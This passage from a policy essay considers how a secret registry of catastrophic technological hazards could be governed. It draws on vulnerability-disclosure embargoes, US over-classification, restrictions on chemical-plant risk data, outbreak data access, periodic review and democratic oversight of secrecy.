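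A public ledger also lets outsiders check whether the custodian keeps its promises. About three weeks after Anthropic's ledger appeared, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day mark without publication. He also pointed out that Anthropic had promised in its policy to publish details after 90 days or upon a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere had promised to wait 45 days after a patch. VulnCheck sells information about flaws and so has an interest in fuller publication, but the criticism holds. In November Anthropic admitted that some serious reports were still overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

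### Shorter embargoes

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and the AI tools that help researchers find a flaw also help others find it. Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw to the Linux kernel team within days, before a fix was ready. Google reports in *Expanding Transparency* that duplicate reports to its reward programme have risen to 15 times their 2023 level. The developer Jeremy Stanley, quoted in Coopersmith's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

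AI also makes it easier to work out a flaw from its patch. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that attackers could now do this almost immediately, so waiting another 30 days before publishing gave users a false sense of secrecy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds that the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, which left no time to negotiate over each one. Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes the details after a fixed number of days, whether or not a fix exists. The limit starts at 90 days and falls to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

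The next table applies the old and new rules to four invented cases, counting from the day of the report.

| Fix ready | Details public under the old rule | Under the 90-day rule | Under the 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

From 2028, a vendor that takes 85 days to fix a flaw will leave its users exposed for 55 days after the flaw is published. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them neglect more serious flaws reported by others, or stop trying, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team phased in the change for that reason and may still allow more time for hardware flaws. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given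 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up".

Three days later Anthropic shortened its deadline. For reports made from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, and it will negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because a serious flaw is no harder for attackers to find than a minor one. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws also makes sense, because those flaws do more damage if attackers find them.

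OpenAI proposed a different answer after a two-month effort to repair two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Researchers using its GPT-5.6 Sol model found one of the flaws, and the security company Wiz independently found and reported both. In OpenAI's plan, maintainers and technical partners first prepare and test a fix. They then tell the organizations that need a head start, then governments, and then a wider group, before releasing the patch. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) lists three criteria for early access: how far an organization protects others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. This order suits a registry better than Microsoft's standing list of members, because each new group learns the secret only when it has work to do.

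Some defenders avoid the problem by searching their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. When the finder can also fix the flaw, nobody needs to send a warning or negotiate a disclosure date. For some entries, a custodian might therefore do better to place its analysts inside the organization that would build the defence.

### The European duty to report

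An embargo normally lets the finder and the vendor decide when governments hear of a flaw. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act removes part of that choice. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn of attackers exploiting a flaw in a product sold in the EU must notify a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), an online guide, gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. Manufacturers must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

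Dozens of security experts objected to an early draft of the law in a 2023 open letter. They feared that governments would hold a constantly updated list of unrepaired flaws, which intelligence agencies could use or thieves could steal. The final law relies partly on safeguards against this. According to the European Commission, the national team that receives a report may, in exceptional cases, delay passing it to teams in other countries. A regulation of December 2025 sets the conditions for such delays. ENISA must protect the platform that holds the reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is too early to judge whether the safeguards work.

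The Chinese rule covers any flaw a company learns of in its products, but the European duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that somebody malicious is already using the flaw, at which point secrecy protects users much less. A registry could adopt the same trigger and require a custodian who found evidence that somebody was building a listed technology to tell named authorities within a day, regardless of the embargo.

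### When an embargo works

The successful cases suggest three conditions for an embargo to work. The first is a known fix, or at least a good idea of one. The protein team could see from the start what a better screening tool would have to do, whereas the processor makers had to improvise and released faulty updates. The other two are a small number of parties and an end date for the embargo.

The last two conditions work together because the risk of a leak grows with both the number of people who know and how long they must keep quiet. Suppose 30 people in each organization know the secret, and each person has the 0.2 per cent yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier for a registry's readers. Each organization then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in any month.

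| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 5 organizations for 3 months | 7% |
| 100 organizations for 3 months | 78% |
| 5 organizations for 3 months, joined by 95 others for the last week | 17% |
| 5 organizations for 20 years | Over 99% |

Telling 95 organizations only in the final week removes most of the risk that they will leak the secret, but a week may be too short for them to do anything useful. The model also assumes that organizations leak independently of one another, and it counts only leaks by people. Spectre and Meltdown were exposed by a visible repair, which could not have been predicted from the number of people who knew the secret.

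### If the defence takes decades

A hazard whose defence needs 20 years fails at least two of these conditions, since there is no fix yet and nobody can promise a date for one. The secret is also unlikely to last. At the 5.7 per cent yearly rediscovery rate that RAND measured for software flaws, there is about a 69 per cent chance that somebody else would find the hazard within 20 years, even if nobody leaked it.

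A publication deadline would also lose its purpose. The threat of publication is useful against a vendor that could repair its product but prefers not to. If no one can yet fix the problem, publication would endanger the public over a delay that nobody caused. A custodian could still use a deadline to force attention without releasing the entry. Coordinated disclosure already includes a similar step, as when Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator after a maintainer fails to answer. If a health ministry had done nothing about an entry after a year, the custodian could take it to a cleared official with authority over the ministry.

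Spectre is the closest software example of a flaw that takes many years to defend against. The patches of January 2018 reduced the danger but did not remove its cause, which lay in how almost every fast processor worked. Researchers kept finding variants for years while chip makers redesigned their products. That work happened mostly in public, because thousands of programmers had to change their own code and could not have done so under an embargo. A defence against a future weapon might also need too many people for the work to stay secret.

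A custodian can partly avoid this by dividing the defence into pieces and keeping secret only the piece that needs it. Better air filters, faster vaccine production and wider screening of DNA orders protect against well-known dangers, so a government can fund them openly without mentioning the registry. The custodian then has to hide only why a particular defence is more urgent than it looks. Narrow repairs, such as adding a new class of sequences to screening software, can each have a short embargo with a few partners and an end date, as in the protein study.

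Some hazards will have no defence that also serves another purpose. For these, the custodian can promise silence only until a scheduled review, and should use the time to limit access to materials and prepare for the secret becoming known. Calling this an embargo would mislead the people who agree to it, because they would expect the silence to end when the work was done.

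## Keeping secrecy from growing: over-classification and release dates

An entry with no fix in sight can stay secret for decades because nobody looks at it again. American officials have long complained about over-classification, which means keeping information secret without sufficient reason or at a higher level of secrecy than it needs. A registry of 200 entries would be tiny compared with the American secrecy system, but its staff would have the same reasons to restrict too much and release too little.

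### Why officials mark too much

Suppose an official thinks there is a small chance, *p*, that publishing a report would do harm. If he leaves it open and harm follows, he may lose his career, a loss we can score at 100. If he marks it secret needlessly, he suffers only a nuisance, perhaps 0.1. He protects himself best by marking the report secret whenever *p* × 100 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.1, which is when *p* exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If he also bore the burden that needless secrecy puts on other people, say 5, he would mark it only above about 4.8 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a sensible person can keep far too much secret without wishing to hide wrongdoing.

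In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and it allows penalties for classifying too much. Agencies seldom impose those penalties, whereas a person who leaks can go to prison.

Most classification decisions repeat an earlier one. A few officials can make information secret in the first place, which is called original classification. Anyone with a clearance who quotes or summarizes that information must carry the marking over, which is called derivative classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 article from a free-speech organization, gives the last government-wide counts. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones,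 or roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one. Many of the derivative decisions are trivial. When government inspectors visited one agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, they found that most were email replies or forwards.

Releasing a document, by contrast, takes work, because somebody has to read it and often consult every agency with an interest in it, any of which may object. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the CIA commonly overrules the State Department when the State Department wants to release a document. In a small registry, the same analysts would probably write new entries and review old ones, and a new hazard would nearly always seem more urgent than a review.

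### Measurements and guesses

A bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan carried out the best-known inquiry and reported in 1997. It found a "culture of secrecy" so entrenched that it wanted Congress to write the rules into law and allow classification only where there was a demonstrable need. The commission drew on officials, outside experts and agency records but did not sample documents to count how many were wrongly secret, so its conclusion is an informed judgement.

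The percentages often quoted for over-classification are guesses. Rodney McDaniel, a senior official on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought that only 10 per cent of classification protected real secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. All three had seen a great deal of secret material, but they relied on memory and their own judgement of what deserves protection.

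The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 came closer to measuring the problem by requiring inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal departments, to examine how their departments classified information. The Justice Department's inspector general sampled documents and reported in 2013 that they gave no indication of widespread misclassification, though some contained unclassified information marked as classified. These audits mainly tested whether officials had followed the rules, so a document would pass if it followed a department guide that told staff to keep harmless facts secret.

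The latest official figures are in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. Its inspectors read 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. This figure does not measure over-classification. The most common fault was that a document cited "multiple sources" for its secrecy without listing them, and others gave the wrong duration or the wrong authority. But a missing source list helps needless secrecy to survive, because a later reader cannot find out whose decision made the document secret or whether that decision still stands.

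So nobody knows what share of American secrets are unnecessary. The office no longer publishes a count of classification decisions, because the agencies' data were too inconsistent to be useful. Its *Security Classification Update FY18* warned that reforming the data collection would take several years. A registry could avoid this problem with little effort by counting its entries, copies and renewals from the first day.

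### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

In 1999, an American law restricted information about chemical hazards that the public lived beside. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress had required American plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan had to estimate how far the worst plausible release would spread and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans on the internet so that residents could press companies to reduce the danger.

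Security officials objected that a searchable national database would let someone overseas compare about 15,000 plants and choose those where an attack could hurt the most people. The EPA agreed to leave the plants' worst-case scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and published them. Congress blocked such requests in August 1999, two months after the plants' filing deadline, with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999).

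The Act gave the president a year to assess how much internet publication would add to the risk of terrorism and how far public disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. He then had to write rules that took both into account. The Justice Department concluded that publication would increase the risk of attack. The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably make plants safer, just as it seemed to have reduced routine pollution. The final rule, in August 2000, put paper copies of the scenarios in reading rooms.

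The EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing to renew the programme's paperwork, describes how access works. There are 55 federal reading rooms for the country and its territories, most open only by appointment. Visitors show photo identification and sign a statement that they have not seen the scenarios of more than ten plants that month. At that rate, comparing all 15,000 plants would take one person 125 years. Visitors may read the pages but not photocopy them or take them away.

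Residents therefore could no longer compare their local plant with others, which might have shown them that a competitor made the same product with far less danger. They can read the scenarios for plants near their home or workplace only if the local emergency planning committee chooses to make them available. They can also type an address into an EPA website to check whether it lies in the danger zone of at least one plant. Like querying a hidden list, this protects the database, but it doesn't help a resident decide what to ask the company to change.

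Emergency planners could still see the scenarios for their own state and share them with colleagues in neighbouring states. For plants elsewhere, they had to ask the EPA in writing. They could now be fined for each plant whose scenario they disclosed without authority, up to $1 million a year in total, and could not publish a ranking of plants. FindLaw's *Amendment To Clean Air Act Changes Risk Management Plan Public Disclosure Requirements*, a legal note from 1999, read the Act as limiting what officials could discuss with the public. One clause does forbid disclosure "in any form", but another confines the restriction to the plans themselves and the EPA's database, so a cautious planner would have had good reason to say nothing at a public meeting.

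Congress still allowed some disclosure. Plants had to hold a public meeting or, if they were small businesses, post a summary. The restriction did not cover the plans' executive summaries. A company could also publish its own scenario, which freed everyone else to discuss it. Researchers could apply for the full data but could not pass any of it on.

Few people use the reading rooms. The EPA counted 36 visits to its headquarters room between 2022 and 2024, and the state and local agencies it had contacted earlier had recorded none. Local agencies do not have to record visits, so the true number may be higher. The EPA says another website has made visits largely unnecessary, but the appointments, identity checks and ban on copying must also put people off. There is no evidence that the restrictions have stopped an attack, but there probably would not be any even if they had. The accidents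 that public pressure would have prevented are equally hard to count.

Congress included two safeguards against permanent secrecy. The ban on disclosure would lapse after a year unless the president issued rules, which came out as the year was ending. The president also had to re-evaluate the rules within six years and publish his reasons if he left them unchanged. But the Act required only one re-evaluation, and the limit of ten plants a month was still in force in 2025.

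### The record of the usual remedies

Of the measures against over-classification, automatic release dates have achieved the most. In 1995 President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to release historically valuable records once they were 25 years old, unless an exemption applied. Agencies declassified about 200 million pages in each of the next two years, more than ten times their usual annual total in the 1980s. But the government repeatedly postponed the first deadline, from 2000 to the end of 2006, and agencies can obtain exemptions that last 50 or even 75 years. Agencies also prefer to check records before releasing them, and in 2024 they had the equivalent of 390 full-time staff working on automatic declassification.

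A deadline also does little for records that people need sooner. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) calls for the release of two sets of papers from the September 11 commission: a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies had told presidents about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks, and seventeen interview transcripts. The commission wanted these papers released, but they are still secret more than two decades after the attacks. The board, which advises the president and Congress, blames outdated methods and a lack of resources. Software may ease the shortage. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables, though that total doesn't show how many the AI judged correctly.

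A duty to give reasons for secrecy works only if somebody checks the reasons. American agencies use classification guides to set out what must be secret and why. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of these guides in 2024 and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the user's judgement, and one did not properly specify when the secrecy would end. At one agency with an acceptable guide, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

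People cleared to read American secrets may formally challenge a classification marking, but few challenges get far. Millions of people hold clearances, yet in 2024 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, the highest body for these disputes, received only one challenge from an authorized holder. The panel upheld the classification but told the National Security Agency to mark exactly which parts of the document were secret. Challenging a marking takes time, may lose the reader the goodwill of colleagues, and brings no reward. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes cash awards for successful challenges and financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify. The penalties would add a reason not to mark documents needlessly to the official's calculation described above.

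The same panel hears appeals from members of the public when an agency refuses their requests for release. Of the 33 documents it considered in 2024, it released 20 in full and 6 in part. These results suggest that agencies' refusals should be independently reviewed. They don't show what share of all American secrets is unnecessary, because people appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents are decades old.

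The panel is slow. In 2024 it decided 14 of these appeals and closed 44 without a ruling, while 34 new ones arrived. That cut the queue by 24, to about 1,200, which would take 50 years to clear at the same pace. Two of the appeals it decided that year had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. A registry's appeal body would therefore need to face a consequence for missing its deadline.

A cap on a registry's size has no close precedent. The American government cut the number of people who can create new secrets from several thousand in 1980 to 1,661 in 2024, and inspectors still found officials who had not used this power for more than a decade. The cut did little to restrain secrecy, because most of the growth came from copying existing secrets into new documents. A registry should therefore cap the number of entries, counting drafts, forms and summaries too.

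If a registry were limited to 200 entries, anyone who wanted to add to a full registry would have to argue that the new entry mattered more than an existing one. This would discourage padding, but analysts might get round the limit by combining two hazards in one entry or keeping an unofficial list. They might also drop an entry that later proved important. It would probably be better to allow a 201st entry, but only with approval from outside the custodian's staff and a public notice that the registry has grown.

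### Lifting limits during an outbreak

Some restrictions need to end suddenly. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments using the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels to lift the limits on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. A related article in *Science* suggests that expert panels could make such exceptions.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the University of Virginia academic who had earlier welcomed the data levels, questions whether a panel could act in time. Doctors most need data about a dangerous virus when the case for restricting that data is strongest. Studies of how mutations changed the new coronavirus's ability to enter human cells or escape antibodies might have fallen under the two strictest levels. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and companies were using such data to choose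 vaccine designs before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

This is a thought experiment, and it may overstate the delay. The strict levels require approval but do not forbid use, so a vaccine company approved in advance could have started immediately. But thousands of scientists who had never studied coronaviruses joined the effort in early 2020, and a committee would have had to vet each of them.

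The exception may also be too narrow. Several of the main vaccines relied on a method of stabilizing a viral protein that researchers had developed years earlier for the virus that causes MERS, a related disease. Lifting limits only on data about the outbreak virus would have left data on its relatives restricted.

But nobody can withdraw released data after the outbreak ends. If officials lifted the limits for every suspicious cluster of cases, they could permanently release data on a virus that soon died out and to which few people were immune. That would be worse than releasing data on a virus already infecting millions, because an attacker would gain less from spreading one that is already widespread.

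One answer is to make release the default. Once a health authority confirms sustained spread of a virus between people, every laboratory approved for any restricted pathogen data could immediately get access to data on that virus and its close relatives. Data on the outbreak virus could become public two weeks later unless the panel objected in writing. The panel would have to act within those two weeks to stop the public release, so its delays could not hold up a vaccine.

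A registry would need similar triggers for hazards outside biology. Analysts writing an entry could name the event that would end its secrecy, such as the first confirmed use of the technology, and draft the version that the custodian would publish.

### Five years unless renewed

Governments set release dates for ordinary secrets on the assumption that information becomes less dangerous with age. This is true of information about troop movements, but a description of a future weapon may become more dangerous as the equipment needed to build it gets cheaper. A registry entry should therefore not become public automatically when its secrecy period ends.

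The Moynihan Commission offers a better starting point, proposing that information lose its protection after 10 years unless an agency specifically certified that the protection was still needed. A registry could use five years, since technology changes quickly, and close expired entries to their readers instead of publishing them. An outside panel would then have 60 days to renew the entry, release it, share it with a wider group of defenders or destroy it. Readers who relied on the entry would have a reason to insist on a prompt review. To renew it, somebody other than the original author would have to state in writing what harm disclosure would do, who would probably cause it, and what had changed since the last review.

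If 200 entries with five-year terms are spread evenly, 40 come due for review each year. If two reviewers and an outside specialist each spend a day on an entry, the work takes 120 working days a year, a little over half of one person's time. But if the custodian wrote all 200 entries in the first year, they would all expire together, so it should give them expiry dates staggered from one to five years ahead. The yearly check on whether somebody can now fix a danger would continue separately and could be much shorter.

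Reviews limit the size of the registry only if they remove entries. Suppose analysts add 20 entries a year to the original 200, and a fifth of the registry comes due for review each year.

| Share of reviewed entries retired | Entries after 20 years | Reviews due that year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 120 |
| 10% | 466 | 93 |
| 25% | 328 | 66 |
| 50% | 200 | 40 |

Reviewers would have to retire half of the entries they examined just to keep the registry at its original size. If entries became public at the rate RAND measured for software flaws, about a quarter would have appeared in the open literature within five years, and reviewers could consider those first. To avoid creating an attention hazard, the custodian could retire these entries by destroying its own versions without an announcement.

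Reviews also expose secrets to more people. Assigning three reviewers to each of 200 entries creates 600 pairings of a reader with an entry every five years, three times as many as if 50 readers each saw only 4 entries. If each entry already has about ten readers, the custodian can choose two of the reviewers from among them, so only the outside specialist is new and each cycle adds 200 pairings.

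The most likely failure is a backlog like that of the American appeals panel. If the custodian completed only 30 of the 40 reviews due each year, 50 entries, a quarter of the registry, would be overdue after five years. Closing overdue entries to readers would make them unusable until they were reviewed, so the custodian would be tempted to renew everything with a standard sentence. It should publish how many entries are due, renewed, retired and overdue each year. A renewal rate of 100 per cent for several years would be a good reason to send in an outside reviewer.

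## Who has the right to decide, and how they answer for it

An outside reviewer can correct a custodian only if somebody has the authority to send the reviewer and act on the findings. Someone has to decide whether the registry should exist, who may read it, and who can overrule the custodian. These decisions call for different people, although a security agency could make all three itself by opening a secret file, clearing its own staff to read it and judging complaints about its own conduct. Whether to keep a registry is a political choice about how much secrecy a society will accept, so a legislature can make it in public. Choosing readers requires knowledge of the entries, so it naturally falls to the custodian. Overruling the custodian requires both that knowledge and independence from the custodian, a combination few people have.

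### Experts and the people they would protect

The case for leaving these decisions to experts is that most people cannot judge the entries and would have to learn the secrets to try. Ćirković's comparison to a car mechanic also applies here, since drivers rely on mechanics whose work they could not do themselves. A vote could not have settled Teller's question about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air. But drivers choose their mechanic, can tell whether the car starts, and can go elsewhere next time, none of which the public could do with a secret registry.

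The case for giving the public a say is that everyone is exposed to a catastrophe, and that assessing one involves more than technical questions. How much useful research to give up for a given reduction in danger also depends on people's values, which differ. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a narrow group now dominates such choices in the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They define an elite as people with decision-making power whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to pick. They say the field fits that definition because it clusters around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, relies heavily on very rich donors, and already advises governments.

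Their complaint bears on what a registry would contain. They say the field's dominant approach treats permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe comparable to extinction, a view they think few people share. Analysts who held that view might list a worldwide ban on some technology as a hazard, while other people would see the ban as a remedy for the hazard the technology poses.

Cremer and Kemp accept that a view isn't wrong just because it is unrepresentative, and that people with very different values agree that extinction would be bad. A registry limited to technologies that could cause mass death would avoid much of the dispute. The public may also favour listing familiar dangers, whereas a registry is useful mainly for unfamiliar ones. The public or its representatives could reasonably set the criteria, such as how many deaths make an event catastrophic, and specialists could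 apply them. But specialists would still choose which technologies to examine, and outsiders could not see what they had overlooked.

### A public registry with secret entries

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that the conflict over secrecy arises within democracy itself, because citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies they want would fail if carried out in the open. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* identifies two justifications for secrecy in his work. One is that the secrecy is necessary, and the other is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the public knows what kinds of secrets officials keep and under what rules. Thompson and Amy Gutmann proposed that a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding something. Citizens can then decide beforehand whether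 the policy is justified and review the details afterwards.

For a registry, this would mean a public law setting out its purpose, rules of access and review dates, while the entries stayed closed to the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes an older test with a similar result. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its underlying principle is incompatible with publicity. Police can announce that they raid criminal gangs without announcing the date of a raid. Similarly, a custodian can safely announce the principle that nobody should publish instructions for killing millions of people. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held, by contrast, that secrecy can sometimes make an action right, and that people should keep even this doctrine fairly quiet. A government that hid the whole registry would be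 following Sidgwick, and its citizens could not object to it because they would not know it existed.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, objects that officials sometimes cannot explain why they are keeping a secret without revealing it. His example is the "black secret", whose existence they will neither confirm nor deny. He also thinks reluctant officials will give only vague reasons. He noted in 2007 that American governments had refused repeated requests over the previous half-century for even general information about the intelligence budget. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had warned that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it covered and soon lead to the release of the details.

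The example is weaker than it looks, because the CIA had already released the intelligence budget totals for 1997 and 1998, and a 2007 law required the government to publish a yearly total, which it has done since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a refusal to confirm or deny can itself pass Kant's test if people have publicly debated the permitted grounds for refusing and there are checks on how officials use them. A custodian could therefore announce that the registry exists but refuse to say whether it has an entry on any particular technology. Thieves would then know there was something to steal, but a hidden registry would probably become known after its first leak anyway, and by then nobody would have agreed to its rules.

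Thompson's other justification, necessity, is harder to keep within limits. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone cannot give a state the authority to keep secrets. If officials may override accountability whenever a threat is grave enough, they can lower the threshold for each unforeseen threat until it no longer constrains them. She discusses a defence of the secrecy around the Manhattan Project, that a democracy's first task is to survive. In her view, a state in such a case can at most be vindicated, meaning that its secrecy remains unjustified but the community may later find that, all things considered, it has no reason to regret it.

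A registry would be easier to defend than the Manhattan Project in one way, because it would be a standing institution whose powers a legislature could debate before any emergency. But it would be harder to defend in another, because the public may never learn enough to judge whether the secrecy was justified. Even the evidence that a registry had prevented a catastrophe would be an entry still too dangerous to publish.

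### Sagar's case against relying on one overseer

Sagar examines each of the usual overseers. Members of a legislative committee can read secrets on the public's behalf, but they depend on the executive to tell them what to look for. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned of the government's warrantless wiretapping from the press. American judges may examine classified documents themselves when somebody sues for their release, but in hundreds of cases they have nearly always accepted the government's view of the harm release would do.

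Sagar's deeper objection would remain even with better access. Ordinary legislators who discover a scandal can tell the public, while members of a secret committee must settle their disagreements privately, usually by majority vote. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, and a majority from the opposition may misuse what it learns. An independent regulator would have the same problem, since citizens would have to assume it was impartial.

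Reviewing decisions afterwards works only once the papers are safe to release. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who favoured such reviews, admitted that he could hardly set a time limit for secrets about defence and foreign relations. Setting one for a registry would be harder, because some of its entries might become more dangerous with age.

Sagar observes that Americans learned about the wiretapping, the secret transfer of prisoners and the harsh interrogations mainly from leaks to newspapers. But leakers are unelected, often anonymous and sometimes wrong, and a government cannot authorize leaks without contradicting its own rules. Whistleblowers who give their names are easier to judge but usually suffer severe consequences. Sagar concludes that democracies rely on the integrity of private individuals to check abuses of public power.

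But his standard is demanding, because he wants citizens to have good reason to trust overseers whose work they cannot see. No single overseer can give them that reason. Several with different interests are less likely to collude, and some leave public evidence of their independence. For example, the committee that reviewed the American bioterrorism assessment published the faulty formula it had found, although its members had worked from secret files.

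Leaks helped opponents of wiretapping, but they would be a much worse way to expose misconduct at a registry. A newspaper can reveal an illegal surveillance programme without giving anyone the means to spy, but a leaked entry could show its readers how to build a weapon. The custodian therefore needs a way for people to report misconduct without revealing the contents of the entry involved.

### One reader who decides for everybody

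Even if all the readers mean well, the one least worried about disclosure can make the registry's secrets public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such groups disclose too often. Suppose several people can each publish a secret, and each estimates, with some random error, whether publication would do more good than harm. Even if it would do more harm, the secret gets out if one person's estimate is optimistic enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

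The model assumes that each person's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the true value of publishing is −1, a single person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent. The next table applies the model to a registry.

| True harm of publishing, in units of a typical error | 1 reader | 10 readers | 50 readers |
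|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2% | 21% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 6.5% |

The model leaves out fear of prison, and colleagues' errors are not independent, so the real figures should be lower. It still explains a danger that background checks cannot remove, because everyone in the model is honest. In the late 1970s, when only about four governments are thought to have known the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They argued that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without scrutiny, and that publishing the mechanism was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

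Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by voting. If five people judge a publication that would do one unit of harm, a majority wrongly favours it only about 3 per cent of the time, while at least one person does so 58 per cent of the time. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", so a registry reader may still believe that the others are wrong. If people cannot consult one another, each should require a larger apparent benefit before acting.

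The main objection to this rule is historical. Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have released the Pentagon Papers, the secret study that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, because most of his cleared colleagues would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judged by past cases, their principle might not have done more good than harm. They suggest that people may remember the rebels who turned out to be right better than those who did damage, and that other pressures to conform may once have been so strong that a bias towards acting alone was helpful. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses their concession against them.

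The proposal to decide by vote leaves open who should vote. If only a registry's readers voted, everyone voting would have sought access and been approved by the custodian, which could tilt the result towards secrecy. Ellsberg might have won a vote on releasing the Pentagon Papers if the public had been included. But the public would have to read a registry entry to vote on it, which would already disclose it, so the best substitute is probably a panel whose members the custodian did not choose.

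The same error appears in reverse when any one member can block a decision. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. If releasing an entry to vaccine makers would bring one unit of benefit, and each of five bodies can refuse, there is again a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly refuses. Both problems are reasons to decide by majority, without letting a single reader publish an entry or a single agency prevent its disclosure.

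### Sole knowledge and unequal states

A reader can also gain power without leaking an entry, by citing it to people who may not see it. In 2006, Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, said that warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he could not give public examples because the programme was highly classified. A custodian could likewise tell a research council to reject a grant because of an entry its members may not see, and a reader with a rival project could use the same excuse. Before an official relies on an entry in this way, someone from another organization should have to read it and confirm that it supports the decision. The custodian could publish the number of such decisions each year.

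Governments could gain much more. If scientists from only one country read an entry about a future weapon, that country could prepare a defence, build the weapon or do both, while its neighbours knew nothing. Cremer and Kemp take nuclear weapons as a warning. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, an arrangement that the writer Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". They also say that nuclear secrecy weakened democratic control and was of doubtful value in stopping the spread of weapons. The comparison is limited because the president's power comes from having missiles ready to launch, not from knowing how they work. But a government with good laboratories could turn a description into a weapon more easily than anybody else.

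Countries without their own specialists would be in the weakest position, because a vote on a governing council is worth little if they have to ask another government's scientists what an entry means. The Libyan warhead drawings went to specialists from nuclear-armed states for good reason, but other countries had to trust those specialists about what the drawings showed.

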